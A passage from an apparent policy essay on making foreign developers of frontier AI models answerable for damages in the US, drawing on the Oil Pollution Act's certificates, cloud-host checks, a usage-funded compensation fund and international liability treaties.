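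Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers from outside the union to appoint an authorized representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the European market. The representative checks the developer's technical documents, keeps copies for the authorities and answers their questions. If the developer breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the authorities why. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, as the act defines it, so the most capable ones are still covered.

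The representative does not insure the developer. However, a separate EU product liability law treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the authorized representative. Victims then have a defendant within the EU, and anyone asked to represent a risky developer has a reason to demand insurance or a large deposit first.

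The same approach in the United States would work for a developer that sells access to its models. It would do much less about model weights released for free, because a developer that wants nothing from American customers has no reason to appoint anyone.

### Why ship certificates work

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 covers foreign firms that might cause a disaster and then disappear without paying. Most ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility from the US Coast Guard before they can use American waters. To get one, the owner must show that it can pay for a spill up to its liability limit, usually through a guarantor. Both the owner and the guarantor must name a US agent. Victims can claim directly against the guarantor, even if the ship flies Liberia's flag and belongs to a company with no other assets.

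This is stronger than an ordinary insurance requirement. When the rules took effect in the mid-1990s, the mutual clubs that cover most large ships refused to provide the guarantees, partly because victims could sue them directly. Specialized guarantors took over the business. An AI certificate on the same terms might also need new companies to back it.

The certificate works because the Coast Guard can turn a ship away or hold it in port, and the government can seize a ship that enters without one. A tanker has to go to Texas to deliver oil there, and it is worth too much to abandon. Lack of insurance can keep ships away even without an order from a port. CSIS notes that insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, which made the passage too financially risky for shipowners.

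Downloaded model weights go straight from one computer to another without passing through a port, and stopping one copy would not stop the next. The developer also loses nothing if the United States blocks or deletes a copy, while a shipowner loses money every day a tanker is held. Once an American has the weights, the developer doesn't need to enter the market again.

Selling access is closer to shipping because the developer needs American customers to keep paying it every month. It may also rely on American app stores, banks and cloud companies. A ban on dealing with uncertified developers would therefore hurt it. In the utilities example, a certificate backed by $2 billion from a guarantor with US assets would raise the victims' recovery from $40 million to as much as $2.04 billion.

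The guarantor would have to be independent enough to pay even when its home government would rather it didn't. CSIS reports that China is using state insurance policy to speed up AI adoption. If a certificate came from a Chinese state insurer with no American assets, victims could have to try to collect in China, so the rules should require a deposit or a guarantor in the United States.

### Hosts, distributors and government buyers

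For downloaded weights, the nearest equivalent to a port is the business that makes the model easy to use. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, more than six 80-gigabyte data-center chips can hold. Many businesses therefore rent such models from a cloud company instead of running them on their own machines.

Congress could require a cloud company that sells access to a foreign model either to check that the developer has a certificate or to take the developer's place in the liability scheme. The company would then be like an importer under the European product liability law. Large cloud companies are suited to this role because they are in the United States, have money and know which models they sell. The requirement should also apply to uninsured American models, so that it doesn't become a disguised trade barrier.

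Requiring cloud hosts to check certificates would leave gaps. A customer can rent bare machines and load the weights itself, and the cloud company may never learn which model is running. Smaller models can run on an office computer without a cloud host. If checking certificates is expensive, some hosts will drop open models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

Websites that only offer files for download would be harder to bind. Many states protect a shop from lawsuits over a manufacturer's defect but remove that protection if the manufacturer is beyond the court's reach. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler in Texas swallowed a battery from a remote control that a Chinese merchant had sold through Amazon, and the merchant did not respond. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon wasn't a "seller" under the state's law because it had never owned the remote. A model repository could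 make a similar argument and add that federal law protects websites from most lawsuits over material that others post. Congress would have to say clearly that the duty applied to repositories, and even then users could get the file from a site abroad.

Federal purchasing rules are the easiest tool, because the government can decide what it buys without regulating anyone else. Agencies could refuse any product built on a frontier model that lacks a certificate. Congress went further in 2018, when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A similar rule for uninsured models would reach much of the defense, software and consulting industries, but a small company that sells only to hospitals or private utilities could ignore it.

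Another option is to require foreign developers to serve Americans through a US subsidiary that keeps its own assets and servers in the country. Victims could then collect from the subsidiary, and the government could shut it down.

China's draft export controls might legally prevent Chinese developers from complying with the American rule. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft of October 16 lists 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If Beijing adopts the draft, a Chinese developer could keep selling access from servers in China but might need Chinese permission to run the same model in Virginia.

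China's draft export list would do little to stop downloads, because it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. Until China adopts a final list, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). Registration gives Beijing a record of what leaves the country but doesn't compensate American victims.

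### Who should pay for an uninsured foreign model?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, first among open-weight models on a widely used index. An American developer that publishes a competing model could owe hundreds of millions of dollars to a US pool after an accident, while Moonshot would owe nothing. Customers might then choose the foreign model because its price includes no insurance. The pool would lose income, and more of the risk would come from models outside it.

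Making the pool also pay for damage from foreign models would help victims but make the unfairness worse. Suppose an uninsured Chinese model causes $5 billion of damage through an American company that can pay only $200 million. If a pool of ten domestic developers covers the remaining $4.8 billion, each owes $480 million for a competitor's product that it could not have inspected or made safer.

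Leaving the victims with $200 million is hard to defend too, because they didn't choose the model. A patient injured by a hospital's software probably doesn't know whether it came from California or Beijing. Other compulsory insurance systems have had this problem. In Britain, motor insurers jointly pay people injured by uninsured drivers, and insured drivers pay for this through their premiums. The Oil Pollution Act set up a fund that can pay for a spill when the polluter doesn't pay or nobody can identify the ship.

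The oil fund is the better precedent for AI because Congress financed it largely with a tax on each barrel, whether the oil was American or imported. A similar fund for AI could collect a small charge on the use of frontier models from cloud companies and other commercial providers, wherever the model was developed. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on such services, a 1% charge would raise $1 billion a year and cover the $4.8 billion loss in about five years. The Treasury could lend the fund the money in the meantime. People who run models on their own machines would not pay the charge, but domestic developers would not have to subsidize their foreign rivals alone.

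The fund could also encourage carelessness, since a business might pick a cheap uninsured model knowing that the fund would compensate anyone harmed. To reduce this risk, the fund should be able to recover its payments from the business that used the model and from any US assets the developer has. Businesses that use uninsured models for dangerous work, such as controlling a power grid, should have to carry their own insurance. The fund would also need a limit on what it pays, perhaps below what the pool provides for members' models, so that developers and their customers still have a reason to prefer insured models.

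An agreement between governments could reduce the number of uninsured foreign models. Each country would require its own developers to carry cover, accept the others' certificates, and compensate victims regardless of nationality. The national laws wouldn't have to match. For example, the nuclear convention has a special clause for the United States that accepts the Price-Anderson Act, provided that the act keeps strict liability for severe accidents, cover for anyone liable, and a minimum amount of money.

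Getting countries to join such a treaty can be slow. The nuclear treaty took nearly 18 years to come into force and had eleven members in early 2023, not including China. Britain joined only in January 2026, according to an IAEA (2026) record. To attract more countries, members have drafted an amendment that would excuse countries without reactors from paying into the fund. The draft is published in the UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026). An AI treaty might need a similar concession for countries that use frontier models but don't build them.

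The rule about courts would be harder to copy. A reactor accident happens in one country, but a faulty model might run on servers in Singapore and injure people in fifty countries on the same day. Letting victims sue where they were hurt would be simple for them, but the developer's insurer could face fifty sets of claims against one policy. Tran also doubts that rival governments will cooperate, since they see AI as a race, and offers principles for a global scheme but no specific institution. An agreement among a few countries that trust one another's courts is more realistic, though it would leave out the Chinese developers whose open models American companies now download.
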